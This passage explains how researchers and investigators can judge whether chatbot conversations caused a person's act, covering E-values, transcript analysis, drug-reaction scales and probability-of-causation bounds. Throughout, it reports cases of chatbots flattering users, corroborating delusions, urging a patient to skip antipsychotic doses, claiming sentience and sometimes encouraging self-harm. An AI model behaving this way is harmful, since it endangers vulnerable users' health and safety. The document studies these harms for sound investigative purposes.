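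In *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues found signs that Italian financial analysts produced less AI-written text during the block. These analysts also issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same firm, a comparison that accounts for news about the firm.

These studies track actions, namely committing code and issuing forecasts, but they measure the effect of losing a work tool rather than the effect of advice or persuasion. Prescription records from April 2023 could support the same comparison for Nora's question, but the effect would be hard to detect because patients who never discussed their medicines with ChatGPT would dilute it.

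### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

Since researchers can never measure every confounder, they can ask how strong an unmeasured one would have to be to explain the whole result. The E-value answers this for a risk ratio, which is the risk among exposed people divided by the risk among unexposed people. For a risk ratio (RR) above 1,

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

If chatbot users are twice as likely as non-users to stop a medicine, the E-value is 2 + √2, or about 3.4. To explain away the doubling, a hidden confounder would need a risk ratio of at least 3.4 with both chatbot use and stopping, beyond what the researchers had adjusted for. One link can be weaker if the other is stronger. A confounder with ratios of *a* and *b* can produce an apparent risk ratio of at most *ab* / (*a* + *b* − 1), so ratios of 10 and 2.25 would also be enough.

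Whether an E-value of 3.4 is reassuring depends on the subject. Dizziness could easily be five times as common among patients who ask a chatbot about their tablets, and could make patients five times as likely to stop taking them. Dizziness alone could then produce a risk ratio of up to 25/9, or about 2.8, even if the chatbot had no effect. An E-value of 3.4 would therefore not be very reassuring in a study that had not measured side effects.

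For the survey of American adults, the E-value is at most about 1.9, and loneliness or unemployment might plausibly be linked that strongly to both AI use and depression. The 1.9 is an upper limit because it treats the odds ratio of 1.3 as a risk ratio, which overstates the association when the outcome is common. The E-value also addresses only confounding. It doesn't establish whether depression came before the AI use, or correct for people who dropped out.

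### Weighing a body of evidence

In 1965 the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill set out nine considerations for judging whether an association is causal. The table below phrases them as questions, based on the short definitions in *Does regular engagement with arts and creative activities improve adolescent mental health*.

| Consideration | Question | Evidence on chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | Is the association large? | Usually small for mood; largely unknown for serious acts |
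| Consistency | Do studies in different settings agree? | Results on loneliness vary with the measure, and results on the Italian block vary with the time window |
| Specificity | Does the outcome go with this exposure alone? | No, since loneliness and missed tablets have many causes |
| Temporality | Did the exposure come first? | Panels give the order of surveys, but rarely the order of a chat and an act |
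| Gradient | Does more exposure go with more of the outcome? | Heavy users often fare worse, but they chose how much to use |
| Plausibility | Is there a believable mechanism? | Several, including less time with people, but few experiments isolate them |
| Coherence | Does the claim fit other knowledge? | Few population records link chatbot use to acts |
| Experiment | Does changing the exposure change the outcome? | Yes for petitions, small donations and purchases; no trials of serious harm |
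| Analogy | Do similar exposures have similar effects? | Human persuasion changes behaviour, but this gives little idea of the size of a chatbot's effect |

The Bradford Hill criteria for causation should not be added up into a score. *GLP-1 and dual GIP/GLP-1 receptor agonists’ psychopharmacology and putative neuropsychiatric associated effects*, which uses them to assess weight-loss and diabetes drugs, describes applying them as interpretive and treats only temporality (the cause comes before the effect) as essential. Low specificity, for instance, hardly counts against a chatbot effect, because most behaviour has several causes.

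*Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) appeals to coherence when it argues that if chatbots could induce psychosis in people with no existing problems, we might expect significantly higher rates of clinical incidents. This is a good argument against a common effect but a weak one against a rare effect. If a billion people use chatbots and one in a million develops psychosis as a result, national statistics would be unlikely to reveal those 1,000 cases spread across the world.

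Even basic panel evidence on suicidal behaviour is limited. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* calls for studies that follow young users, including adolescents already at high risk, and measure chatbot use and suicidal thoughts often enough to detect changes within a person. A small proportion of users of companion apps have said that the app prevented a suicide attempt, so these studies would need to look for benefit as well as harm. They should also record whether participants seek treatment, since a chatbot might delay professional help without worsening symptoms at first.

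## Analysing the transcript of one case

Panels and natural experiments describe groups, but a family or a doctor usually starts with one person and a chat history. A complete record is good evidence of what each side wrote and in what order, but poor evidence of what the person would otherwise have done. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, a bereaved father says that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his teenage son's sessions with ChatGPT. The count shows what the son and ChatGPT discussed, but it can't establish what would have happened without those sessions.

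### Securing the full record

Investigators should get both the user's own account export and the provider's log, and compare them message by message. The export may lack chats that the user deleted, and the log may lack chats that the provider has since erased. Screenshots are weaker evidence because they leave out what came before and anyone can edit them. On the day a file arrives, investigators should compute its cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. A matching hash later shows that nobody has changed the file since that day, but not that the file was genuine when it arrived, so investigators still need the second copy for comparison. They also have to establish who was typing, because families share tablets and accounts.

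A transcript may not show everything the model received, such as a system prompt (standing instructions from the company), custom instructions from the user, or notes saved from earlier chats. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his thirties whose ChatGPT transcript is full of praise for his supposed spiritual awakening. He doesn't ask for praise in the transcript, but they point out that he may have done so in a separate chat they did not have. If he did, the flattery is weaker evidence of how the model normally behaves.

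The model version also matters, because without it nobody can rerun the conversation to see how typical the replies were. This information is easy to lose. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, and could not tell which model nine of them had used.

Treatment can also destroy evidence. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) reports the real case closest to Nora's. A 19-year-old with psychosis spent several hours a day talking to a chatbot he called Noah, which encouraged him to skip doses of his antipsychotic. He and his doctors agreed on a safety plan that included deleting the chat history. Deleting it may well have been good for him, but anyone in that position should export the history first.

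### Putting the messages on a timeline

The next step is to place the messages on one timeline with events outside the chat, such as prescriptions, appointments, arguments, nights without sleep, and texts to friends. Time zones need care, because an error of a few hours can make a reply appear to come before an act that it followed.

In Shah and Morrin's case, the transcript begins after the man had taken psilocybin, ketamine and cocaine, so the chatbot's replies in it can't have started the episode. Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause. Days later, he refused an antipsychotic in the emergency department, citing the chatbot's advice. The transcript shows that the chatbot had already advised him against that drug, so its advice could plausibly have influenced his refusal.

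*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents found thousands of chatbot messages after she became manic. The log began three months before she reached hospital, while the acute symptoms had lasted a week. In that time she probably had a virus and was drinking highly caffeinated energy drinks. Someone who read only the messages would see months of escalating chat followed by a breakdown, and would miss the probable virus and the caffeine.

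Investigators should not look for one fatal message. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that users tend to drift into crisis over days or weeks and that risk rarely appears at a single tipping point. An excerpt chosen for its shock value may come from late in that process.

### Coding the messages

Coding means giving each message labels from a fixed list, such as "recommends seeing a doctor". Coders should not know what the person went on to do, because someone who knows that a story ended badly will read ordinary remarks as encouragement. One way to prevent this is to remove the messages that reveal the outcome and mix the rest with conversations from people who came to no harm. The labels should describe what a message contains ("agrees that the tablet is the cause") rather than its supposed effect ("persuades the user"). Counting manipulative techniques cannot replace this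 work, because they do not reliably predict how much a conversation changes anyone.

Moore and colleagues started with 53 codes and cut them to 28, some for the user's messages and some for the chatbot's. A Gemini model then applied them to 391,562 messages, reading each one with the three before it. The model couldn't see how the story ended, which is a kind of blinding, but it could also easily miss that an alarming message was part of a role-play agreed on much earlier.

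To check the model, the researchers coded 560 messages themselves, 20 for each code. The model matched the majority of three human raters 77.9 percent of the time, but some of that agreement is luck. Cohen's kappa takes the luck out:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The model's kappa was 0.566, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 49 percent of messages. Among the human raters, Fleiss' kappa, a related measure, was 0.613. So the model agreed with people almost as well as they agreed with one another, although the comparison slightly favors the model because a majority vote is more stable than any single rater's judgment. Agreement between the model and the humans was also much lower than average for some codes, and was only 0.08 for messages in which the chatbot misrepresents its abilities.

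In a single case, the rare messages often matter most. Two of the researchers checked every message the model had flagged as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts, and confirmed 69 of the 81 flagged as suicidal and 82 of the 133 flagged as violent. Checking only flagged messages removes false alarms but doesn't find messages the model missed. An investigator with a few thousand messages should have people read all of them.

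### Logs from people who report harm

Moore and colleagues found their participants through a survey, a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and journalists. In the logs, when users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4 percent of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9 percent. One participant died by suicide. The researchers can report how the chatbots responded without a comparison group, but they would need one to show that those responses changed what participants did.

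In 18 of the 19 logs, the chatbot claimed to have feelings or otherwise presented itself as sentient. If chatbots do this in nearly every long, personal conversation, the behaviour can't explain why these 19 people came to harm and others did not. If they do it in only a tenth of such conversations, the behaviour is associated with harm, although confounding could still explain the association. We can't tell which is true, because everyone in the study reported harm and the researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusions.

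The order of messages in the logs doesn't establish what caused what either. After a message from either side expressing romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Romantic talk may keep people chatting, or people who are already absorbed may be more likely to turn romantic. Moore and colleagues leave the direction of causation open in their abstract and describe their results as correlations. But their analysis can't support the claim in their conclusion that relational themes "promoted" very long conversations.

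Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, tried to work out how users and chatbots influence each other, using 390,447 messages donated by 19 people. They labelled each message as endorsing a delusion or not, then used a statistical model to predict each label from the earlier messages. In the model, the user and the chatbot each had a fading influence on both themselves and the other. Removing the chatbot's influence on the user from the model made its predictions much worse (a likelihood-ratio statistic of 2,988, where about 8 would have been statistically significant). Users had a strong but brief influence on the chatbot. The chatbot's influence on users was weaker but lasted longer, and its influence on itself lasted longest.

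This is evidence against the idea that the chatbot merely echoes the user, but it has the same weakness as the cross-lagged models. If a manic episode is building, the chatbot's replies can help predict the user's next message without having any effect on it. Labelling errors make this worse, because the classifier missed about a fifth of the user messages that human raters considered delusional, and the statistical model treats the classifier's labels as correct. Mehta and colleagues state that coming first is necessary for a cause but not sufficient. The outcome they measure is also another message, not something the user did away from the screen.

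### Users who describe acting and regretting it

*Who's in Charge?*, a study led by researchers at Anthropic, covers 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, so its sample is not limited to people who report harm. An AI model checked the conversations for signs that users had acted against their own values or on a false belief, and other software grouped the results into summaries so that nobody had to read private chats.

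In 0.018 percent of conversations, or roughly 270, users appeared to have acted in a way that did not reflect their values. Typically they sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then came back upset. The summaries include phrases like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition", though these are illustrative rather than exact quotations. In another 0.048 percent, or about 720, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and some had acted on it by ending relationships or filing documents.

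If someone pastes Claude's words into a message to their ex and sends it, Claude clearly caused the wording. It may not have caused them to contact their ex at all, because they might have written something worse on their own. Regret is weak evidence that Claude caused the contact, since people also regret messages they wrote themselves, and blaming the chatbot may be more comfortable.

The researchers consider their figures a likely lower bound, since they could see only one conversation at a time and many people never return to report what happened. Most users with distorted beliefs still held those beliefs, so a search for regret would have missed these users. But errors could also make the figures too high. The researchers report that over 95 percent of the model's ratings fell within one severity level of a human's, which is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

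### Hospital records

Psychiatric records include patients who would never volunteer for a study, but they show chatbot use only if someone noted it. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a search of the records of nearly 54,000 Danish patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". For 38 of them, chatbot use seemed to have had harmful effects, most often involving delusions. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the work, thinks many more cases went unrecorded, though he attributes part of the rise in recorded cases over time to staff becoming more aware of chatbots. The researchers stress that they have not documented a direct causal relationship. Østergaard still urges people with severe mental illness to be cautious. This is reasonable, because a doctor needs less evidence to advise caution than to blame a chatbot for a particular patient's relapse.

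*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) searched the records of 215,712 patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee and identified 28 whose chatbot use had, in the raters' judgement, made psychosis worse. The raters judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of these cases and had triggered new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three. These labels are causal judgements, which the raters based on clinicians' notes rather than the chats.

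Seventeen of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with three of 17 patients with psychosis whose chatbot use was harmless. Bergson and colleagues suggest that early illness may make people more vulnerable. Clinicians may also ask more about a patient's life during a first episode and so hear more about chatbots. The researchers say their design can't establish causation and ask for studies that include chat logs. *The Parallel Consultation* observes that some patients don't disclose what they told a chatbot, so the notes can lack detail even when a patient is open about using one.

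### Testing rival explanations

When similar cases can't show what the person would have done without the conversation, an investigator can at least ask what else might have led to the act and whether the record fits those explanations. This works best if the investigator writes down what each explanation predicts before reading the transcript, because almost any transcript can be made to fit an explanation afterwards.

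| Rival explanation | What the record should contain if it is true | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Prior intent | The person states the plan or starts acting on it before any encouragement, or keeps rephrasing a question until the chatbot agrees | Early messages weigh both sides, and the plan first appears after a particular reply |
| Illness | Symptoms, sleepless nights or disordered writing come before the chatbot endorses anything, and appear in messages to other people too | Sleep and writing stay normal until well into the conversations |
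| Other people | The person quotes a relative, doctor or online contact, and changes their mind between chats | Other people urged the opposite, and the person answered them with the chatbot's arguments |
| Other media | The person pastes links or makes claims that the chatbot had not made | The person repeats an error or odd phrase that the chatbot introduced |

An error by the chatbot is especially useful because it is easier to trace. If the chatbot invents a side effect and the user later mentions it to a friend, the idea almost certainly came from the chat. This shows that the user took in the message, but they may still have acted for other reasons.

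People don't tell a chatbot everything, so a transcript that never mentions a quarrel is weak evidence that there was no quarrel. The investigator also has to check phones and browsing histories and ask people what they remember.

A rival explanation can also be true without ruling out the chatbot as a cause. The girl in Aquilina's report had a family history of mood disorder and was later diagnosed with bipolar disorder. Perhaps she would have become ill that month anyway, or perhaps she was vulnerable and the nightly chats, which kept her awake for hours, triggered the illness. In the second case the chats were a cause, even though they would not have affected most children that way. The illness refutes the causal claim only if it was enough to produce the same outcome without the chatbot.

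### Psychological autopsy

Investigators of unexplained deaths have long faced this problem. In a psychological autopsy, they interview people who knew the dead person and compare these accounts with medical and other records. The psychologist Edwin Shneidman helped develop the method to tell suicides from other deaths, and researchers now use it to study why people die by suicide.

A psychological autopsy works quite well for establishing whether someone was ill. *A psychological autopsy study of suicide among Inuit in Nunavut* cites a study of 131 people that compared diagnoses made this way with those clinicians had made while the people were alive. Kappa was 0.84 for the main psychiatric disorders and 0.65 for personality disorders, both higher than the figures for coding chat messages. Explaining why someone did something is harder. After an explosion killed 47 sailors on the USS Iowa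 in 1989, the US Navy blamed a deliberate act by one crewman, relying mainly on a similar analysis by the FBI. *APA's expert panel in the congressional review of the USS Iowa incident* recounts that a congressional committee strongly criticized the finding, partly because of a review by psychologists. Otto, Poythress and colleagues (1993) examined these experts' reports in *An Empirical Study of the Reports of APA's Peer Review Panel* and found that they varied considerably, with consensus only on broad categories. They warned that nobody had established the reliability and validity of such reconstructions.

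A chat log improves on this method because the person wrote it at the time, but the interviews still have their usual faults. *How to integrate proxy data from two informants in life event assessment* notes that informants commonly contradict one another, and *Impulsivity and aggression in suicide across age and sex* warns that they may exaggerate some behaviour in hindsight. A family that has just discovered the person was secretly using a chatbot may likewise connect every odd evening they remember to it. Interviewers should therefore ask about the person's last months before they mention the chatbot.

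The study of impulsivity and aggression also had a control group of people who died of natural causes or in accidents. A similar study could compare the chat logs of people who died by suicide with those of people of the same age who died in other ways. Confounding could still affect the results, but they would show which features of the logs are more common before a suicide than before other deaths.

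### Scales for drug reactions

Doctors who suspect that a drug harmed a patient also have to judge a single case, and many use a checklist. The Naranjo scale, published in 1981, has ten questions, and each answer scores points. A total of 9 or more means "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful". The table shows the scale applied to Nora's case, treating the conversations as the drug and her decision to stop the tablets as the reaction.

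| Question (points for yes / no) | Nora | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Are there earlier conclusive reports? (+1 / 0) | Case reports only | 0 |
| Did the event follow the exposure? (+2 / −1) | She stopped after the chats | +2 |
| Did it improve when the exposure ended? (+1 / 0) | She stayed off the tablets | 0 |
| Did it return when the exposure resumed? (+2 / −1) | Unknown | 0 |
| Could something else have caused it? (−1 / +2) | Dizziness | −1 |
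| Did it return with a placebo? (−1 / +1) | Unknown | 0 |
| Was the drug at a toxic level in the blood? (+1 / 0) | No equivalent | 0 |
| Did it vary with the dose? (+1 / 0) | Unknown | 0 |
| Had a similar exposure done this before? (+1 / 0) | Unknown | 0 |
| Does objective evidence confirm the event? (+1 / 0) | Pharmacy record | +1 |

The total is 2, which means "possible". If the event is defined as missing doses, it began before the first chat, so the second answer scores −1, the total falls to −1, and the verdict becomes "doubtful". The points were also chosen for drugs, and there is no reason to think they suit conversations, so the questions are more useful than the score.

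The World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre developed the WHO-UMC system, which uses descriptions instead of points. A case is "probable" if the timing and the response to stopping the drug are reasonable and no other explanation is likely. A "possible" case may have another likely explanation. Nora's case is again "possible", as are most cases in which a person talks to a chatbot about what is troubling them.

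Both systems give weight to dechallenge (stopping the drug) and rechallenge (starting it again). Because people remember conversations, an effect that persists after the chats end is only weak evidence that the chatbot didn't cause it. Improvement can also mislead when treatment changes at the same time. Noah's user got better over about three months as he used the chatbot less, but his doctors had also switched him to long-acting injections, so he no longer had a daily dose to skip, whatever Noah advised. In Shah and Morrin's case, the ban on ChatGPT coincided with antipsychotic treatment and better sleep. Weeks later, with limits on chatbot use already in his care plan, the man again refused the same antipsychotic. He might therefore have refused it the first time even without ChatGPT's advice, although he could still have been remembering that advice when he refused again.

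Nobody should restart a dangerous conversation to see whether the harm returns, but a long record may contain natural pauses, such as a holiday or a lapsed subscription. If a patient repeatedly skips doses in the weeks he chats and takes them in the weeks he doesn't, there is stronger evidence that the chatbot led him to skip them, provided that his symptoms don't come and go on the same schedule. This method works only for acts that people repeat and can reverse, so it can't be used to explain a death.

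### Nora's week

Suppose Nora agrees to an investigation. Her exported transcript matches the provider's log, and the investigators also examine her phone and pharmacy record and interview her sister.

| When | In the chat | Outside the chat |
|---|---|---|
| Weekend before | Nothing | Skips two doses and texts her sister that she is "about done" with the tablets |
| Monday | Asks whether the tablet could cause dizziness, and the chatbot calls it a likely cause | Takes her tablet |
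| Wednesday | Asks again and gets the same answer | Orders a repeat prescription |
| Thursday | Asks how long the dizziness might last | Her sister tells her to ring the doctor, and she doesn't |
| Friday | The chatbot mentions diet and exercise, and she asks which foods to avoid | Takes her tablet |
| Sunday | Writes that she will "try food first" | Takes her tablet |
| Next Monday | Nothing | Stops taking the tablets |
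| 30 days later | Nothing | Has not collected the repeat prescription |

Two coders read Nora's messages mixed in with those of other patients, without knowing whether she stopped taking the tablet. They agree that the chatbot blames the tablet in most of its replies and never suggests consulting a doctor or pharmacist. They also find that the chatbot is the first to mention diet, on Friday, and that Nora adopts the idea within two days. Later arguments about causation are unlikely to change these findings.

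Prior intent is the strongest rival explanation. Nora's first question in the transcript sounds open-minded, and only the text to her sister shows that she was already thinking of giving up. But on Wednesday she ordered more tablets, which people who have decided to stop don't usually do. The investigators should check whether an app placed the order automatically, because an automatic order wouldn't show what she intended. Dizziness also remains a possible explanation, and they should ask whether it got worse over the second weekend. Her sister's influence is an unlikely explanation, because her sister argued against stopping.

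The record therefore gives good support to the claim that the chatbot provided Nora's plan for managing without tablets, and weaker support to the claim that it turned her from a wavering patient into one who stopped. If the comparison is with a safer model that would have told her to ring the pharmacist, one small clue is that her sister gave her much the same advice on Thursday and she ignored it. She might have listened to a chatbot she had consulted every evening, but her messages don't show whether she would have.

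## Moving from a group effect to one person's decision

Nora's record doesn't show whether she would have stopped taking her tablets without the chatbot. Group data can't show this either, but they can put limits on the probability of causation, which is the chance that someone who acted after a conversation would not have acted without it.

The petition experiments are an easier place to start than Nora's tablets, because the researchers randomly assigned the chats and counted the signatures. Suppose a participant named Tom had the persuasive chat and signed. The chat caused him to sign if he would not have signed after the neutral chat.

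### From two signing rates to a range

In the second petition experiment, the persuasive chat raised the share of people who signed by 19.7 percentage points. If, for illustration, 20 percent sign after the neutral chat, then 39.7 percent sign after the persuasive one. A group of 1,000 people can contain four types, depending on whether each person would sign after each chat.

| Type | After the persuasive chat | After the neutral chat | Fewest persuaded | Most persuaded |
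|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuaded | Signs | Doesn't sign | 197 | 397 |
| Signs anyway | Signs | Signs | 200 | 0 |
| Put off | Doesn't sign | Signs | 0 | 200 |
| Never signs | Doesn't sign | Doesn't sign | 603 | 403 |

The trial shows only that 397 people would sign after the persuasive chat and 200 after the neutral one. If the persuasive chat deters nobody, it persuades 197 of the 397 signers, just under half. At the other extreme, it persuades all 397 signers and deters all 200 people who would have signed after the neutral chat. That is far-fetched, but the signing rates alone don't rule it out. Tom's probability of causation is therefore somewhere between 0.496 and 1.

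Write p1 for the share who act after the conversation and p0 for the share who act after the comparator. If p1 is at least as large as p0, the same reasoning gives

(p1 − p0) / p1 ≤ probability of causation ≤ the smaller of 1 and (1 − p0) / p1

Tian and Pearl showed in *Probabilities of Causation* (2000) that these bounds are sharp, which means nobody can narrow them without more information or stronger assumptions. A larger trial would measure p1 and p0 more precisely, but the gap between the bounds would remain. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) describes this uncertainty as irreducible, even with the best possible data on the effects of causes.

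Calculating the bounds requires more than the size of the effect. The first four rows below have an effect of 19.7 points, and the last row is for a rare act. All the control rates are illustrative.

| Rate after the comparator | Rate after the conversation | Relative risk (p1 / p0) | Probability of causation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 34.7% | 2.3 | 0.57 to 1 |
| 20% | 39.7% | 1.99 | 0.50 to 1 |
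| 40% | 59.7% | 1.5 | 0.33 to 1 |
| 60% | 79.7% | 1.3 | 0.25 to 0.50 |
| 10 per 100,000 | 13 per 100,000 | 1.3 | 0.23 to 1 |

The more people would sign anyway, the less likely it is that the conversation made the difference for any one signer. The upper bound on that probability falls below 100 percent only when the signing rates with and without the conversation (p1 and p0) add up to more than 100 percent, so trials of rare acts cannot show that the conversation probably wasn't the cause.

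Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. The second petition experiment had roughly 8,000 people in the persuasion group and 2,000 in the control group. With groups of that size and a measured control rate of 20 percent, the lower bound could be anywhere from about 0.45 to 0.54. For the rare act, it could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.41, even in a trial with a million people in each group.

People often have more options than acting or not acting. They might skip some doses of a medicine, for example, or stop taking it altogether. Shu and Li (2026), in *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation*, prove a formula for exposures and outcomes with any number of levels, so an analyst could treat these as different outcomes.

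### When a chatbot also prevents the act

If the conversation never stops anyone from acting, the "put off" row is empty and the lower bound is the exact answer. Epidemiologists call this the no-prevention assumption. It may be reasonable for a toxic chemical but is hard to defend for a chatbot, which can talk one user into something and another out of it. In the chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied, chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to help far more often than they encouraged it. It would be odd to assume that only encouragement could change what people did.

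In the example of the rare act that rises from 10 to 13 cases per 100,000 people, if the chatbot prevented no cases, it caused 3 of the 13, so the probability that it caused a given case is 0.23. If it instead prevented 4 of the original 10 cases and caused 7 others, the total is still 13, but the probability is 0.54. If it prevented 4 cases and caused only 3, the total would fall to 9, but the chatbot would still have caused a third of them.

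A trial can refute the no-prevention assumption by finding that fewer people act after the conversation than without it, but it can't confirm the assumption, because nobody can observe what the same person would do both with and without the conversation. Tian and Pearl offer a further check, which compares a random group kept off chatbots with similar people who choose for themselves whether to use them. If the group kept off chatbots acts more often, chatbots must be preventing some acts. Passing this check proves little, because chatbots may still prevent some acts while causing more.

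### The doubling-of-risk rule

The lower bound can also be written as 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the relative risk, so it exceeds one half when RR exceeds 2. Civil courts commonly ask whether a claim is more probable than not, so lawyers and judges have long been drawn to the idea that an exposure probably caused a person's illness if it at least doubles the risk.

*Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks to Infer Specific Causation*, a post on the legal blog Tortini, collects American examples. In *Cook v. United States* (1982), about a nerve disorder that followed swine flu vaccination, a federal court reasoned that a relative risk above two meant a better than even chance that the vaccine had caused a given case. According to another Tortini post, a federal appeals court held in 2009 that Texas law requires a doubling of the relative risk to prove causation. Other courts have resisted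 this reasoning. In 1999, an appeals court rejected a trial court's "doubling dose" analysis in litigation over the Three Mile Island nuclear accident.

Some compensation schemes use similar calculations. *Methods to recognize work-related cancer in workplaces, the general population, and by experts in the clinic* reports that national insurance schemes in some countries accept a cancer as work-related if the exposure doubles the risk. *Probability of causation for occupational cancer after exposure to ionizing radiation* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2018) reports that South Korea has calculated the probability of causation in radiation cancer claims since 2005.

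South Korea's Supreme Court took the opposite approach in a tobacco case. It held that a link between smoking and lung cancer in a population does not necessarily show that smoking caused one person's cancer, because other risk factors may have been involved. Broadbent (2015), in *Epidemiological evidence in law*, objects that this confuses probability with certainty. If smokers are 20 times as likely as non-smokers to get lung cancer, the probability that smoking caused a typical smoker's cancer is at least 0.95.

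Courts treat a doubled risk both as sufficient and as necessary to show probable causation. Treating it as sufficient is sound if the study is free of confounding and the person resembles its participants, and Tian and Pearl call this a conservative reading of "more probable than not". Treating it as necessary is much harder to defend, because a relative risk of 1.8 gives only a lower bound of 0.44 on the probability of causation, which could be as high as 1. Greenland (1999), in *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose*, complains that experts so often present the lower bound as the probability itself that the error has entered judicial precedents and legislation.

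The lawyer who writes Tortini replies that such objections are "potentially true" but that the burden of proof stays with the party making the claim. That is fair if the claimant has only the relative risk, since a probability somewhere between 44 and 100 percent doesn't establish that causation is more likely than not. But the reply doesn't support an expert who testifies that the probability *is* 44 percent.

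### Acts brought forward in time

Even when the conversation prevents no one from acting, the rule can miss people who would otherwise have acted later. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 patients would stop taking a medicine within a year without a chatbot, and 220 would stop with one. Of those 220, 20 would not otherwise have stopped that year, and another 100 would have stopped several months later. The relative risk at the end of the year is 1.1, so the rule gives a probability of only 0.09. Yet the chatbot changed whether or when 120 of the 220 patients stopped, or 55 percent.

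Whether those 100 patients count depends on the claim. Höfler (2005), in *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, explains that courts treat an exposure as a cause if the outcome would otherwise have happened later or not at all. By that definition, the calculation is right only if almost none of the cases would ever have happened without the exposure. Estimating how many cases the exposure only brought forward requires a model of how the outcome develops, and such models are rarely available even for diseases.

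The problem is worst for deaths, because over a long enough follow-up everyone in both groups dies and the relative risk is 1. *Years of Life Lost due to exposure* illustrates this with two exposed people and their unexposed twins. One exposed person dies during the study, his twin dies later in the study, and the other pair survive. Each group ends with one death, even though the exposure made one person die sooner.

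Researchers can reduce the error by measuring risk over shorter periods, as Tortini's *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015) argues. A one-month window would include many of the 100 patients who stopped early. But in later months the chatbot might seem to protect people, because many of those likely to stop would already have stopped. A study used to support the claim about Nora should count stops within the period the claim specifies.

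Broadbent also raises the problem philosophers call pre-emption, in which one cause brings about an outcome that another would otherwise have produced. If Nora would otherwise have found a patients' forum and stopped on the same day, the counterfactual definition implies that the chatbot did not cause her to stop. Many people would still say that it did, because she followed the chatbot's plan. Broadbent agrees, which is another reason he treats 1 − 1/RR only as a minimum. In an earlier paper, *Epidemiological evidence in proof of specific causation*, he argues that proof requires a relative risk above 2 only under restrictive biological assumptions.

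### Prior intent and other individual facts

The average can also mislead because it combines different kinds of people. In a hypothetical trial, researchers randomly assign patients taking a tablet to either a general-purpose chatbot or a safer model that refers medication questions to a pharmacist. Half the patients have side effects. The general-purpose chatbot tends to attribute their symptoms to the tablet, but it reassures patients who have none.

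| Patients | Stop with the safer model | Stop with the general-purpose chatbot | Probability of causation |
|---|---|---|---|
| With side effects | 24% | 60% | 0.60 to 1 |
| Without side effects | 12% | 6% | 0 to 1 |
| All | 18% | 33% | 0.45 to 1 |

The risk is two and a half times as high with the chatbot among patients with side effects, though it less than doubles overall. If we know that Nora was dizzy, the first row applies to her. *The Probability of Causation* (Dawid, Musio and Murtas, 2017) shows that the breakdown helps even if nobody knows which row a patient belongs in. The chatbot causes at least 36 of every 100 patients with side effects to stop, which is at least 18 of every 100 patients overall. Since 33 of every 100 stop, the lower bound rises from 0.45 to 18/33, or 0.55.

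Prior intent can change the answer even more. Suppose that a fifth of the patients with side effects had told someone before the trial that they were nearly ready to give up. Of these patients, 60 percent stop with the safer model and 80 percent stop with the general-purpose chatbot, so their probability of causation is between 0.25 and 0.50. For the other patients with side effects, the rates are 15 and 55 percent, and the probability is between 0.73 and 1. Evidence of prior intent, even a single text message, could therefore change the conclusion from the chatbot probably being the cause to it probably not being the cause.

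A large effect in a subgroup does not guarantee a high probability of causation for its members. In the petition experiments, the rise in signing came mostly from people who already supported the cause. If the chat raised signing from 50 to 75 percent among supporters and from 4 to 10 percent among everyone else, the effect would be about four times as large among supporters. But the probability that the chat caused a given supporter who signed to do so would be between 0.33 and 0.67, while for anyone else who signed it would be at least 0.60.

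Facts used to sort people into groups must date from before the conversation. Nora's message that she would "try food first" doesn't qualify, because the chatbot may have caused it. But if a trial measures an intermediate step like this, the data can sometimes lower the upper bound. Suppose a chatbot raises the share of patients who make a plan to manage without tablets from 2.5 to 25 percent, and affects whether patients stop taking tablets only through this plan. Of those with a plan, 90 percent stop, compared with 10 percent of those without one. Overall, 30 percent stop with the chatbot and 12 percent without it.

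These are Dawid and colleagues' figures, applied to a chatbot. The signing-rate formula would give a range of 0.6 to 1. But a quarter of the patients who use the chatbot and stop made no plan, and the chatbot could have caused almost none of those cases, so the upper bound falls to 0.76. The calculation fails if the chatbot also affects stopping in some way other than through planning, such as by making patients more worried about side effects, or if something else leads people both to plan and to stop.

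### Adding data on people who chose to use a chatbot

Researchers assign trial participants to use a chatbot, whereas Nora chose to open one. Tian and Pearl show how to allow for this difference by combining trial data with records of people who chose for themselves whether to use a chatbot.

In the earlier invented example of confounding, 30 percent of patients who discussed their medicine with a chatbot stopped taking it, compared with 12 percent of those who did not. If the two groups were comparable, the relative risk would be 2.5, and the probability that a user who stopped would not have stopped without the conversation would be at least 0.60. Suppose 300 of 1,000 patients use a chatbot, so 90 users and 84 non-users stop. In a separate trial, researchers keep a random group of similar patients off chatbots, and 15.9 percent stop.

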